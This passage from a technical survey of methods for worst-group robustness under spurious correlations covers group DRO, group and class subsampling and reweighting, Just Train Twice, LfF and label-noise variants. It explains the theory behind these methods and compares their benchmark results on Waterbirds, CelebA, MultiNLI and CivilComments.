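Labeling is usually the larger burden. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, which means 162,770 annotated faces for CelebA and 206,175 annotated sentence pairs for MultiNLI. A word search is enough to label the negations in MultiNLI, but not most other attributes. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists the need for group labels and the resources needed to retrain the whole network as the method's drawbacks.

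Researchers still use group DRO as a reference for what full group labels can achieve. A comparison in *SAGE* (2026) reports that it reaches worst-group accuracy of 89.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, close to the 2019 results. Group DRO also serves as the last stage of methods that predict the group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* describes two of these, SSA and GIC, among its baselines. SSA learns to predict the spurious attribute from a limited number of annotated examples, while GIC learns to predict it by comparing the training set with a second dataset in which the groups have different proportions. Both combine the predicted attribute with the class label to form groups. SSA then runs group DRO on these groups, and GIC can do the same.

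## Subsampling and reweighting groups to equal size

Group DRO changes the group weights throughout training. A developer can instead fix the balance in advance, by discarding examples from large groups or by drawing examples from small groups more often. Idrissi and colleagues tried both, for groups and for classes, which makes four baselines:

- Subsampling by group (SUBG) randomly discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. The selection takes place once, before training.
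- Subsampling by class (SUBY) does the same with classes.
- Reweighting by group (RWG) keeps all the data but draws from every group equally often, so batches are balanced on average.
- Reweighting by class (RWY) draws from every class equally often.

Subsampling and reweighting by class need no group labels for training. Terminology varies between papers. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) calls subsampling "subsetting" and reweighting "upsampling", and reserves "upweighting" for multiplying the loss of rare examples. Drawing an example ten times as often has the same effect on average as multiplying its loss by ten.

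Subsampling by group discards most of the data. The table follows from the group counts given earlier.

| Dataset | Full training set | Subsampled by class | Subsampled by group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 2,226 | 224 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 48,534 | 5,548 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 205,866 | 9,126 |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 61,030 | 50,924 |

Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest leaves Waterbirds with four groups of 56 training images and CelebA with 3.4% of its training images. Reweighting by group keeps every image, but the 56 images of waterbirds on land then make up a quarter of each batch on average, so the model sees each of them about 21 times per epoch.

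Balancing the classes does not remove the spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, subsampling by class keeps about 1,057 landbirds on land and 56 on water, along with 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. The background still predicts the label for 95% of the images.

### Why weights fade and deletions do not

If a linear classifier can separate the classes, long training with the logistic loss leads to the same maximum-margin boundary whatever the group weights.

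Suppose the inputs lie on a line, with two examples of a common class at 0 and 1 and one example of a rare class at 3. The classifier computes $f(x) = wx + b$ and predicts the rare class when the result is positive. Let $z$ be the margin of an example, meaning $f(x)$ with its sign flipped for the common class. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to $e^{-z}$ for a large margin. Giving the rare example a weight $q$ then has the effect

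$$q\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \log q)}.$$

The weight acts like a fixed deduction of $\log q$ from the margin. But training keeps reducing the loss by increasing $w$, so the margins grow without limit and the deduction matters less and less. For a given $w$, the best boundary is at about

$$x = 2 - \frac{\log q}{2w}.$$

With a weight of 50, the boundary is at 1.61 when $w$ is 5, at 1.96 when $w$ is 50, and at 1.996 when $w$ is 500. As $w$ grows, the boundary approaches 2, which is halfway between the nearest examples of the two classes and where it would have been without the weight.

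Discarding the common example at 1 moves the boundary to 1.5, where it stays however long training lasts. Discarding the one at 0 would not move the boundary. Idrissi and colleagues explain more generally that positive weights cannot change which examples determine the maximum-margin boundary, whereas subsampling probably removes some of those examples.

The argument depends on the loss function. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier demonstrations of the failure all used losses with an exponential tail. If the loss instead falls as $1/z$, a weight of $q$ turns it into $1/(z/q)$. This rescales the margin rather than shifting it, so the boundary in the example would stay at about 1.25 for every $w$.

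### What an overparameterised model memorises

This explains why weights lose their effect, but not why the resulting boundary relies on the shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, answer that question with a linear model of data that have a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, each either 1 or −1. Every input has three parts:

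$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2_{\text{core}}), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma^2_{\text{spu}}), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N} I_N\right).$$

The core feature is a noisy copy of the label, and the spurious feature is a noisy copy of the attribute. The $N$ noise features contain no information about either. When $N$ is much larger than the number of training examples, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the model's parameters therefore changes the output for that example and barely changes it for the others, so the model can memorise individual examples.

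The maximum-margin classifier has the shortest parameter vector that gives every training example a margin of at least one, and each memorised example makes that vector longer. Sagawa and colleagues compare a model that uses the spurious feature with one that uses a noisy core feature. The first has to memorise only the minority examples, so the squared length of its parameter vector grows with their number, $n_{\min}$. The second has to memorise some fraction of all $n$ examples.

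Suppose a dataset of 3,000 examples includes two minority groups of 150 each, and the core feature alone misclassifies 16% of every group. A model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise the 300 minority examples, fewer than the 480 it would have to memorise if it relied on the core feature. After all four groups are subsampled to 150 examples, the shortcut still leaves 300 to memorise, but the core feature leaves only 96.

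Their theorem makes this precise for an extreme case, with at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example and an almost noiseless spurious feature. With enough noise features, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A reweighted model with no noise features and unlimited data has a worst-group error below one quarter. The theorem describes a mechanism but does not apply directly to Waterbirds, which has only 19 majority images per minority image.

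Sagawa and colleagues caution that the core feature need not be noisier than the spurious one in practice. A simulation by Idrissi and colleagues suggests that the problem can arise even when it isn't. A classifier using only their core feature would misclassify about one example in 100 billion, but the spurious feature has four times the scale, so a model learns it faster. With 1,200 noise features, a model trained with ERM relied on the spurious feature and memorised the minority examples. Subsampling by group produced a model that used the core feature. Reweighting by group did too, but only with carefully timed early stopping.

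Later theory omits the noise features. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) considers groups whose centres differ along a core direction and a perpendicular spurious direction, and proves that a classifier pointing only along the core direction has the lowest worst-group error. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) summarises a 2023 result that the tails of the data strongly influence the worst-group accuracy of a maximum-margin classifier. The most extreme examples in a large group tend to lie further from its centre because the group has more examples. In a normal distribution, the largest of 56 draws is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 3,498 is about 3.6 above. Subsampling the groups to equal size makes their extremes more similar.

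### Larger models

If memorisation is the problem, larger models trained with reweighting should do worse on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA by making the layers of a ResNet-10, a small image network, up to 96 times wider. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit all the data had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. Without reweighting, the worst-group error was above 50% at every width.

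Subsampling by group reversed the trend, so that larger models did better both on the worst group and on average. A large subsampled network had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted one. Their average errors were almost equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%, but both were more than double the 4.6% of the best ERM network.

The Waterbirds experiment used a linear classifier on random combinations of features from a fixed ResNet-18. With reweighting, the worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations and at least 42.4% for models that fit all the training data. A strong penalty on large parameters removed much of the harm on both datasets, consistent with the results for group DRO.

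In simulations, large models no longer did worse than small ones when the majority and minority groups were equally large, or when the spurious feature contained only noise. In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy if the classes were suitably balanced.

### The comparison by Idrissi and colleagues

Idrissi and colleagues compared the four baselines with ERM, group DRO and *Just Train Twice* (JTT), which gives extra weight to examples that a first model misclassifies. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the image datasets and BERT on the text datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations and ran each five times. They chose the combination and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations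 over the runs in brackets.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | no | 79.7 (3.7) | 85.5 (1.0) | 67.6 (1.2) | 61.3 (2.0) | 73.5 |
| JTT | no | 75.6 (7.7) | 85.6 (0.2) | 67.5 (1.9) | 67.8 (1.6) | 74.1 |
| RWY | no | 82.9 (2.2) | 86.1 (0.7) | 68.0 (1.9) | 67.5 (0.6) | 76.2 |
| SUBY | no | 79.9 (3.3) | 82.4 (1.7) | 64.9 (1.4) | 51.2 (3.0) | 69.6 |
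| RWG | yes | 84.3 (1.8) | 87.6 (1.6) | 69.6 (1.0) | 72.0 (1.9) | 78.4 |
| SUBG | yes | 85.6 (2.3) | 89.1 (1.1) | 68.9 (0.8) | 71.8 (1.4) | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 (1.1) | 87.1 (3.4) | 78.0 (0.7) | 69.9 (1.2) | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest average, but its 1.7-point lead over subsampling by group comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling by group averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Most of class reweighting's 2.1-point lead over JTT comes from CelebA, where JTT varied greatly between runs. Idrissi and colleagues tested for significance and found only two clear differences among methods with the same access to group labels: group DRO was better on MultiNLI, and subsampling by class was worse on CivilComments.

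MultiNLI also gives a rough idea of how much to trust small differences between methods. Its classes are almost equal in size, so subsampling by class discards just 309 of 206,175 pairs and is practically the same as ERM, yet the two differ by 2.7 points. The random choice of hyperparameters probably explains much of this gap, since the five best settings for subsampling by class ranged from 56.2% to 64.9%.

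Group DRO leads the next method by much more on MultiNLI, 8.4 points, and the 2019 group DRO paper found a similar advantage over upweighting. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Only 7% of the pairs contain negations, so the model must learn other features anyway. Balancing the groups raises the share with negations to half, and subsampling also discards 96% of the pairs. Results on CivilComments support this explanation. Its attribute is also only weakly predictive, but 40% of its comments mention an identity, and both forms of group balancing did at least as well as group DRO.

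### Training time and regularisation

One epoch took a median of 5 minutes with subsampling by group, 39 with ERM or group DRO, and 74 with JTT. Total training time also depends on the number of epochs, which varies by method. On CelebA, the best subsampled model had processed about 45,000 images when training stopped, compared with 2.5 million for group DRO. On Waterbirds, however, the best subsampled model made 175 passes through its 224 images, processing about 39,000 in total, compared with about 14,000 for reweighting by group, which stopped after three epochs.

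Idrissi and colleagues also restricted the choice to models with a weak penalty and no early stopping. Average worst-group accuracy then fell by 12 points for reweighting by group, 10.3 for group DRO and only 1.5 for subsampling by group. ERM, which uses no group weights, fell by 9.4 points, so the fading effect of the weights can't explain all of the decline. The lead over ERM is a better measure of that effect. It shrank from 4.9 to 2.3 points for reweighting, as the theory would suggest, but only from 7.0 to 6.1 for group DRO. The text models trained for only seven epochs and may not have come close enough to zero loss for the theory to apply.

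The paper also suggests that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling, because the model trains on all the rare examples before it has trained on all the common ones. It estimates that the best reweighted CelebA model, stopped after three epochs, had trained on only 44% of the majority examples. But the paper's formula gives 44% after one epoch and 83% after three, so the resemblance is weaker than claimed.

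LaBonte and colleagues tested class balancing without early stopping. They trained ConvNeXt-V2, a newer image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. On CelebA and CivilComments, reweighting by class raised worst-group accuracy at first, but the accuracy collapsed as training continued and ended no higher than without balancing. They believe the models overfitted to the minority group within the rarer class, such as blond men in CelebA, because reweighting repeats that group's examples so often.

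LaBonte and colleagues also disagree with Idrissi and colleagues' advice to avoid subsampling by class. In their experiments, it helped on CelebA, where it keeps every blond man and raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. It hurt on Waterbirds, where it cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. Their rule is that subsampling by class hurts when the larger class contains a small minority group. This rule doesn't explain the 51.2% on CivilComments in the earlier comparison, since over 11,000 harmless comments that mention an identity would remain. To combine the benefits of subsampling and reweighting, they discard part of the larger class and reweight the rest. This mixture beat both methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but it didn't beat subsampling on CelebA.

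### Whether equal groups are the best mix

All four baselines assume that groups should be equal in size. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) notes that equal groups may not give the highest worst-group accuracy, though they often come close. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang et al., 2026) tests the assumption directly.

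In their theory, they model each group as a normal distribution of features and compute the linear classifier with the highest accuracy on a given training mix. They score it mainly by *adjusted accuracy*, the average of the four group accuracies. In one setting, training on equal groups scored 92.1%, and a tenth of the 117,649 mixes they tried scored above 91.8%.

In this model, no mix of groups gives higher adjusted accuracy than equal groups, because the classifier maximises accuracy on its training distribution and adjusted accuracy weights all groups equally. Other mixes can do as well, though. According to Pan and colleagues' equations, the best classifier ignores the spurious attribute whenever the classes are equally common and the attribute is equally common in both. Half landbirds and half waterbirds, with 90% of each on land, would do as well as four equal groups. On CelebA, such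 a mix could include all 24,267 blond faces and an equal number of other faces with the same share of men, for a total of 48,534 images instead of 5,548 with equal groups. However, the theory assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show how well a network would learn from the few men in that set.

Pan and colleagues varied the share of one class and, within each class, how often the attribute matches the label, using seven values for each of these three proportions. For each of four datasets, they trained a model on each of the 343 resulting mixes, using ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. On their synthetic version of Waterbirds, training on equal groups gave an adjusted accuracy of 95.3%, while the best tenth of the mixes gave 95.9% to 96.6%.

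Each mix had only one run, so picking the best of 343 favours mixes that scored well by chance. When the researchers repeated top mixes three times, the averages ranged from 95.4% to 96.5%. Some were no better than equal groups, but the best stayed about one point ahead. With a vision transformer, the mixes selected with ResNet-50 scored 95.8% to 97.3%, compared with 96.1% for equal groups. These results support the claim that several mixes work about as well as equal groups, and give weaker evidence that some work better.

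The paper also proposes a method for deciding which examples to collect next. It estimates how easily a model can detect the label and the attribute, then follows the gradient of the predicted adjusted accuracy with respect to the three proportions. Pan and colleagues compared this with moving straight towards equal groups, from three skewed starting mixes on each of four datasets. After 15 steps, the gradient method had higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 cases, by 1.4 to 12.2 points. The difference in adjusted accuracy was statistically significant in seven. They had chosen starting mixes where the theory predicted a large difference, and the two approaches tended to converge later, so the experiment shows that the gradient method improves accuracy faster from some mixes, but not that its final accuracy is higher.

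A final test applied the idea to resampling 9,000 synthetic Waterbirds images, in groups of 1,124, 28, 6,404 and 1,444. Repeating images until every group had 6,404 gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, compared with 37.6% for the original data. This fits the theory of fading weights, since repetition is a form of reweighting. Resampling to the gradient method's target group sizes raised worst-group accuracy to 54.1%. Those groups were unequal, but the two classes were nearly the same size and the same background appeared in 87% of one and 89% of the other, much like the ties in the theory.

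For subsampling, the gradient method kept 454 images and equalizing the groups kept 112, so any advantage of the gradient method may come from having four times as much data. The published scores for equal groups also contain an error, since they list a worst-group accuracy of 83.7% and an adjusted accuracy of 77.7%, and the worst group's accuracy can't exceed the average of all groups.

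## Just Train Twice: upweighting misclassified examples

Group balancing and group DRO both require a group label for every training example. Liu and colleagues designed *Just Train Twice* (JTT) to use a first model's mistakes instead of these labels. A briefly trained network tends to learn the shortcut before the core feature, so it classifies most landbirds on land correctly but misclassifies many waterbirds on land. Its mistakes on the training set therefore include many minority examples.

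### Why early mistakes point to minority groups

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, studied when networks learn a shortcut first. One of their datasets, Colored MNIST, consists of handwritten digits in colours that usually match the digit. When the colour matched in 99% of the training images, a network trained to recognise the digits scored only 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. When the researchers instead trained a network to name the colour, with the digit as the spurious attribute, accuracy was 99.97%, almost the same as without the correlation. The correlation did harm only when the spurious attribute was easier to learn than the label.

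The training losses differed in the same way. When colour was the shortcut, the loss on images with matching colours soon fell close to zero. The loss on the other images rose at first and began to fall only when the network had almost finished fitting the matching ones. In the swapped task, the two losses were nearly the same.

The network's mistakes are therefore most informative early in training, before it has fitted every training example and stopped making mistakes. However, these early mistakes would not reveal a shortcut that the network learns late.

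### The two stages

In the first stage, JTT trains an *identification model* with ERM for $T$ epochs. The training examples it misclassifies form the error set $E$. In the second stage, JTT trains a new model on all the data but multiplies the loss of the examples in the error set by a factor $\lambda$:

$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta;(x,y)) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta;(x,y)).$$

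In practice, Liu and colleagues repeat each example in the error set $\lambda$ times per epoch. The developer uses only the second model.

JTT adds two hyperparameters, $T$ and $\lambda$, to those of ERM, and is the same as ERM when $\lambda = 1$. If $T$ is too large, the identification model also fits the minority examples, and the error set becomes less informative. When Liu and colleagues varied $T$ between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high from 40 to 60 and lower on either side.

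The settings with the best worst-group accuracy on the group-labelled validation set were 60 epochs and an upweighting factor of 100 on Waterbirds, one epoch and a factor of 50 on CelebA, and two epochs and a factor of 6 on both text datasets. Sixty epochs can still count as brief training because the learning rate was very low and the penalty on large parameters was strong.

### CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure

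Liu and colleagues compared JTT with two other methods that need no group labels for training. CVaR DRO is a form of distributionally robust optimisation that minimises the *conditional value at risk*, the average loss over the worst cases:

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta) = \max_{q}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i q_i = 1, \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

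The worst weighting gives the maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses, so the objective is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. For Waterbirds with $\alpha = 0.2$, this fraction is 959 images, and the set changes as the model trains.

The objective is also an upper bound on the loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, since weighting its members equally stays within the limit on $q_i$. For the bound to cover the 56 waterbirds on land, $\alpha$ must be about 0.012 or less. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and 0.2 worked best. At that value, the bound covers only the two majority groups.

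Learning from Failure (LfF), the method of Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. The first is meant to rely on the shortcut. If $p$ is the probability that it gives to the correct label, its loss is the *generalised cross-entropy*

$$\text{GCE}(p) = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \nabla_\theta\, \text{GCE}(p) = p^{\,q}\; \nabla_\theta\, \text{CE}(p),$$

where $\text{CE}(p) = -\log p$ is the usual loss and $q$ is now a hyperparameter between 0 and 1. With $q = 0.5$, an example that the network classifies correctly with probability 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual gradient. An example with probability 0.1 keeps 32%. The network thus learns mostly from examples it already finds easy, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut.

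The second network trains with the usual loss, but each example has the weight

$$W = \frac{\text{CE}(p_B)}{\text{CE}(p_B) + \text{CE}(p_D)},$$

where $p_B$ and $p_D$ are the probabilities from the first and second networks. Suppose the first network gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.05 of being a waterbird and the second gives it 0.5. The losses are 3.0 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.81. For a landbird on land with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9, the weight is 0.09.

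On Colored MNIST, with colour matching the digit in 99.5% of training images, LfF raised accuracy on balanced test data from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 59.7%. Nam and colleagues compared the two methods in twelve settings across Colored MNIST and two sets of corrupted photographs, and LfF scored higher in eleven.

### Results on the four datasets

LfF performed worse on the standard datasets. The table lists the test accuracies (%) that Liu and colleagues reported in 2021, using a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text.

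| Dataset | Accuracy | ERM | CVaR DRO | LfF | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | worst group | 72.6 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| | average | 97.3 | 96.0 | 91.2 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | worst group | 47.2 | 64.4 | 77.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| | average | 95.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | worst group | 67.9 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| | average | 82.4 | 82.0 | 80.8 | 78.6 | 81.4 |
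| CivilComments | worst group | 57.4 | 60.5 | 58.8 | 69.3 | 69.9 |
| | average | 92.6 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 91.1 | 88.9 |

JTT had the highest worst-group accuracy on all four datasets among methods that don't use group labels for the training data. On average, it closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Its average accuracy was lower than ERM's by 4.0 points on Waterbirds, 7.6 on CelebA, 3.8 on MultiNLI and 1.5 on CivilComments. Group DRO had higher worst-group and average accuracy than JTT on every dataset except CivilComments, so training without group labels usually lowers accuracy on the common groups too.

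Against the stronger ERM baseline of Idrissi and colleagues, JTT's average lead was only 0.6 points.

### Inside the error set

Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to check which examples JTT had selected. On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land (recall), but they made up only 19.1% of the set (precision). That is 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, in a set of about 257 images. The paper also reports how over-represented each group is, so we can estimate the rest of the set. The last column shows each group's share of the images the second model sees in an epoch, when every image in the error set appears 100 times.

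| Group | Training images | Images in the error set | Share of the training set | Share after upweighting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |

The share of waterbirds on land rises from 1.2% to about 16%. But more than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which the shortcut classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the identification model misclassifies them because waterbirds are the rarer class.

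These apparent false alarms are useful. In the original data, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds are on water. After upweighting, about 75% of waterbirds and 64% of landbirds are, so the background is a weak predictor of bird type. The groups are far from equal in size, but the mix is close to the kind that worked well in Pan and colleagues' theory, where the spurious attribute is equally common in both classes.

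The error sets for the other datasets also contain many examples from the rarer class. On CelebA, the set has about 14,000 faces, 9% of them blond men and about 76% blond women. On CivilComments, each of the eight toxic groups is about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, while the non-toxic groups are at most 0.09 times as common. Upweighting this set is therefore nearly the same as upweighting the toxic class. This fits the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, in which JTT and class reweighting scored almost the same on CivilComments.

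The identification model made far more mistakes on MultiNLI, where the error set contains roughly 61,000 of the 206,175 sentence pairs. The worst group is only 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data. JTT's gain over ERM was also smallest on MultiNLI, at 4.7 points.

### Which properties of the error set matter

To test whether the choice of individual images matters, Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with another from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.7% to 86.0%. When they instead removed the waterbirds on water from the set, accuracy on the worst group fell to 80.7%.

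They attribute the second result to class imbalance, but the group counts suggest another explanation. If the upweighting factor stayed at 100, only about 18% of the waterbirds in an epoch would be on water after the removal, compared with 64% of the landbirds, so the background would predict the label in the wrong direction. But the class imbalance would be about as large as before, with waterbirds making up 36% of the images instead of 64%.

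In another test, Liu and colleagues replaced the error-set images whose background matched the bird with random images that also had a matching background, and worst-group accuracy dropped considerably. This result is compatible with the view that JTT works by changing the mix of groups, although it seems to contradict the finding that individual images don't matter. The swap changes the mix too, because nearly all the original images were waterbirds on water, while about three quarters of the random ones would be landbirds on land.

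Upweighting only the examples that contradict the shortcut gives lower worst-group accuracy than JTT, even with true group labels. Liu and colleagues report that this baseline reached 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT. It upweights both contradicting groups by the same factor, so it can't correct for the difference in size between the classes.

The Just Train Twice paper also tests whether the error set has to stay fixed. After the usual first stage, this experiment replaced the set at regular intervals with the examples the second model was currently misclassifying, and the hyperparameters were retuned for each interval. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% with an update every 10 epochs, 72.1% with 20, 86.8% with 30 and 88.6% with 50. Updating every 10 or 20 epochs clearly hurt accuracy, but updating every 30 or 50 did not, so the paper's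 conclusion that a fixed set is critical is somewhat too strong.

A likely reason is that a model soon learns the upweighted examples, which then lose their extra weight and may be forgotten. CVaR DRO, which updates its selection at every step, showed this instability. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land that it upweighted sometimes fell to 20%, whereas JTT upweighted nearly 90% of them throughout. On CelebA, the best $\alpha$ was so small that CVaR DRO upweighted only 13% of the blond men, compared with 95% for JTT.

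### Mislabelled examples

A model can also misclassify a training example because the example's label is wrong. Suppose a classifier uses only the background on Waterbirds, and someone flips 10% of the training labels at random. About 456 of the 4,555 majority images then have a label that doesn't match their background, so they enter the error set. Of the 240 minority images, 216 keep their correct label and also enter it. The other 24 are left out because their wrong label matches the background. About two thirds of the error set is mislabelled. With an upweighting factor of 100, mislabelled images make up 64% of each epoch in the second stage.

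*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) measured how much label noise lowers accuracy by flipping labels in Waterbirds and CelebA and training a ResNet-50 with several methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. END is the method the paper proposes.

| Dataset | Method | No flipped labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
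|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| | LfF | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 66.0 |
| | JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| | END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| CelebA | ERM | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| | LfF | 78.8 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| | JTT | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| | END | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |

With 20% of the labels flipped, JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 13.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model had mostly learned to give the opposite answer, as one would expect if wrong labels dominated its training. ERM's accuracy fell by only a few points. LfF's accuracy fell sharply on CelebA but hardly changed on Waterbirds, so the effect also depends on the dataset.

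Oh and colleagues ran JTT with the experimental set-up from the original papers, which suited clean labels. A developer with a clean validation set could have noticed the collapse to 2.7% and lowered $\lambda$ towards 1, which would have brought JTT back to the level of ERM. The experiment therefore shows that JTT loses its advantage under label noise.

END selects examples by the uncertainty of the identification model rather than by its errors. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the predicted probabilities, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. This formula does not use the recorded label, so a wrong label can affect the selection only indirectly, if the identification model memorised it. Oh and colleagues therefore train that model with a loss less sensitive to wrong labels, penalise overconfident predictions and average over several snapshots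 of the model. With 30% of the labels flipped, up to 30% of the images that END selected on Waterbirds belonged to minority groups, compared with 5% in the data.

They also tested END on naturally noisy measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins. On the Davis dataset, upweighting the examples with the highest loss increased the worst group's squared error from 0.86 to 1.20, while END reduced it to 0.79.

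A noise-resistant loss alone doesn't solve the problem for methods that select examples by error. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, point out that when a model resists wrong labels, its predictions differ from those labels, which puts the mislabeled examples in the error set. They tested two methods, SELF and RAD, that use an error set to retrain only a network's last layer. With 10% of the labels flipped, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.8% to 7.6% for SELF and from 91.2% to 79.3% for RAD. SELF keeps the examples with the highest loss, which are the most likely to have wrong labels.

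Stromberg and colleagues propose correcting the labels before looking for errors. They give each image the majority label among its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. With 10% label noise, this raised worst-group accuracy to 89.6% for SELF and 90.7% for RAD. However, they took the features from a network trained on clean labels and tuned the methods on clean data, so the results may be worse where all the labels are noisy.

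### Other ways to infer groups

Many later methods keep JTT's two-stage structure but change how they find the minority examples or what they do with them. EIIL uses an ERM model's errors to divide the training data into groups, then trains a model whose predictions should work equally well in each group. SPARE clusters a model's outputs after the first one or two epochs. CnC uses a first model's mistakes to select examples for contrastive learning, which moves their features closer together or further apart.

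*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects results from earlier papers. In these results, worst-group accuracy averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments is 76.3% for EIIL, 79.0% for JTT and 82.1% for CnC. XRM, which infers groups without true group labels even for validation, averages 83.1% when combined with group DRO. The earlier papers used different protocols, so these differences are only a rough guide.

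*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) removes the need to choose when to stop the first stage. A fully trained network makes almost no mistakes on the training set, but Kumar reasons that it has memorised the minority examples individually, which should make its predictions for them less stable. The method blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. It then splits each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrains the network, sampling equally from the four resulting sets.

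On Waterbirds, this flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy with a ResNet-50 rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar balanced the true groups.

Recall was 70.4% for the two minority groups together, and precision was 36.6%. Kumar argues that the false positives do little harm, but the results by group cast some doubt on this. About 255 of the 385 flagged landbirds were on land, so landbirds on water still made up only about 9% of the training draws. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose by 3.2 points, compared with 11.9 points using the true groups.

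The explanation for the flagged images is also uncertain. Blurring removes fine detail from the bird but keeps the background colours, so a prediction could flip because the network falls back on the shortcut. If so, the method would work only for shortcuts that survive blurring. The evidence so far comes from a single training run on one dataset with one blur setting.

ProME, the method of Wang and colleagues, ranks the training examples rather than looking for outright errors. After a short period of ordinary training, it averages the features of each class to get a prototype $\mu_y$ and computes a margin for every example:

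$$s(x, y) = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{1-y}),$$

where $\phi(x)$ stands for the features of the input. A low margin means that the example resembles the other class almost as much as its own, or more. ProME splits the training set at the median margin and continues training with penalties that discourage differences between the two halves. Finally, it refits the last layer on validation data with group labels.

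The split is necessarily coarse because only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images contradict the shortcut. Even with a perfect ranking, 90% of the low-margin half would be majority-group images.

With a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, ProME reached worst-group accuracies of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The inferred groups seem to contribute little to these results. In a controlled comparison on Waterbirds, the penalties raised worst-group accuracy from 73.0% to 78.9% before the last layer was refitted. After refitting, the model scored 90.3% with the penalties and 90.7% without them. Splitting the data by loss instead of margin did at least as well, with 81.2% before refitting and 91.6% after.

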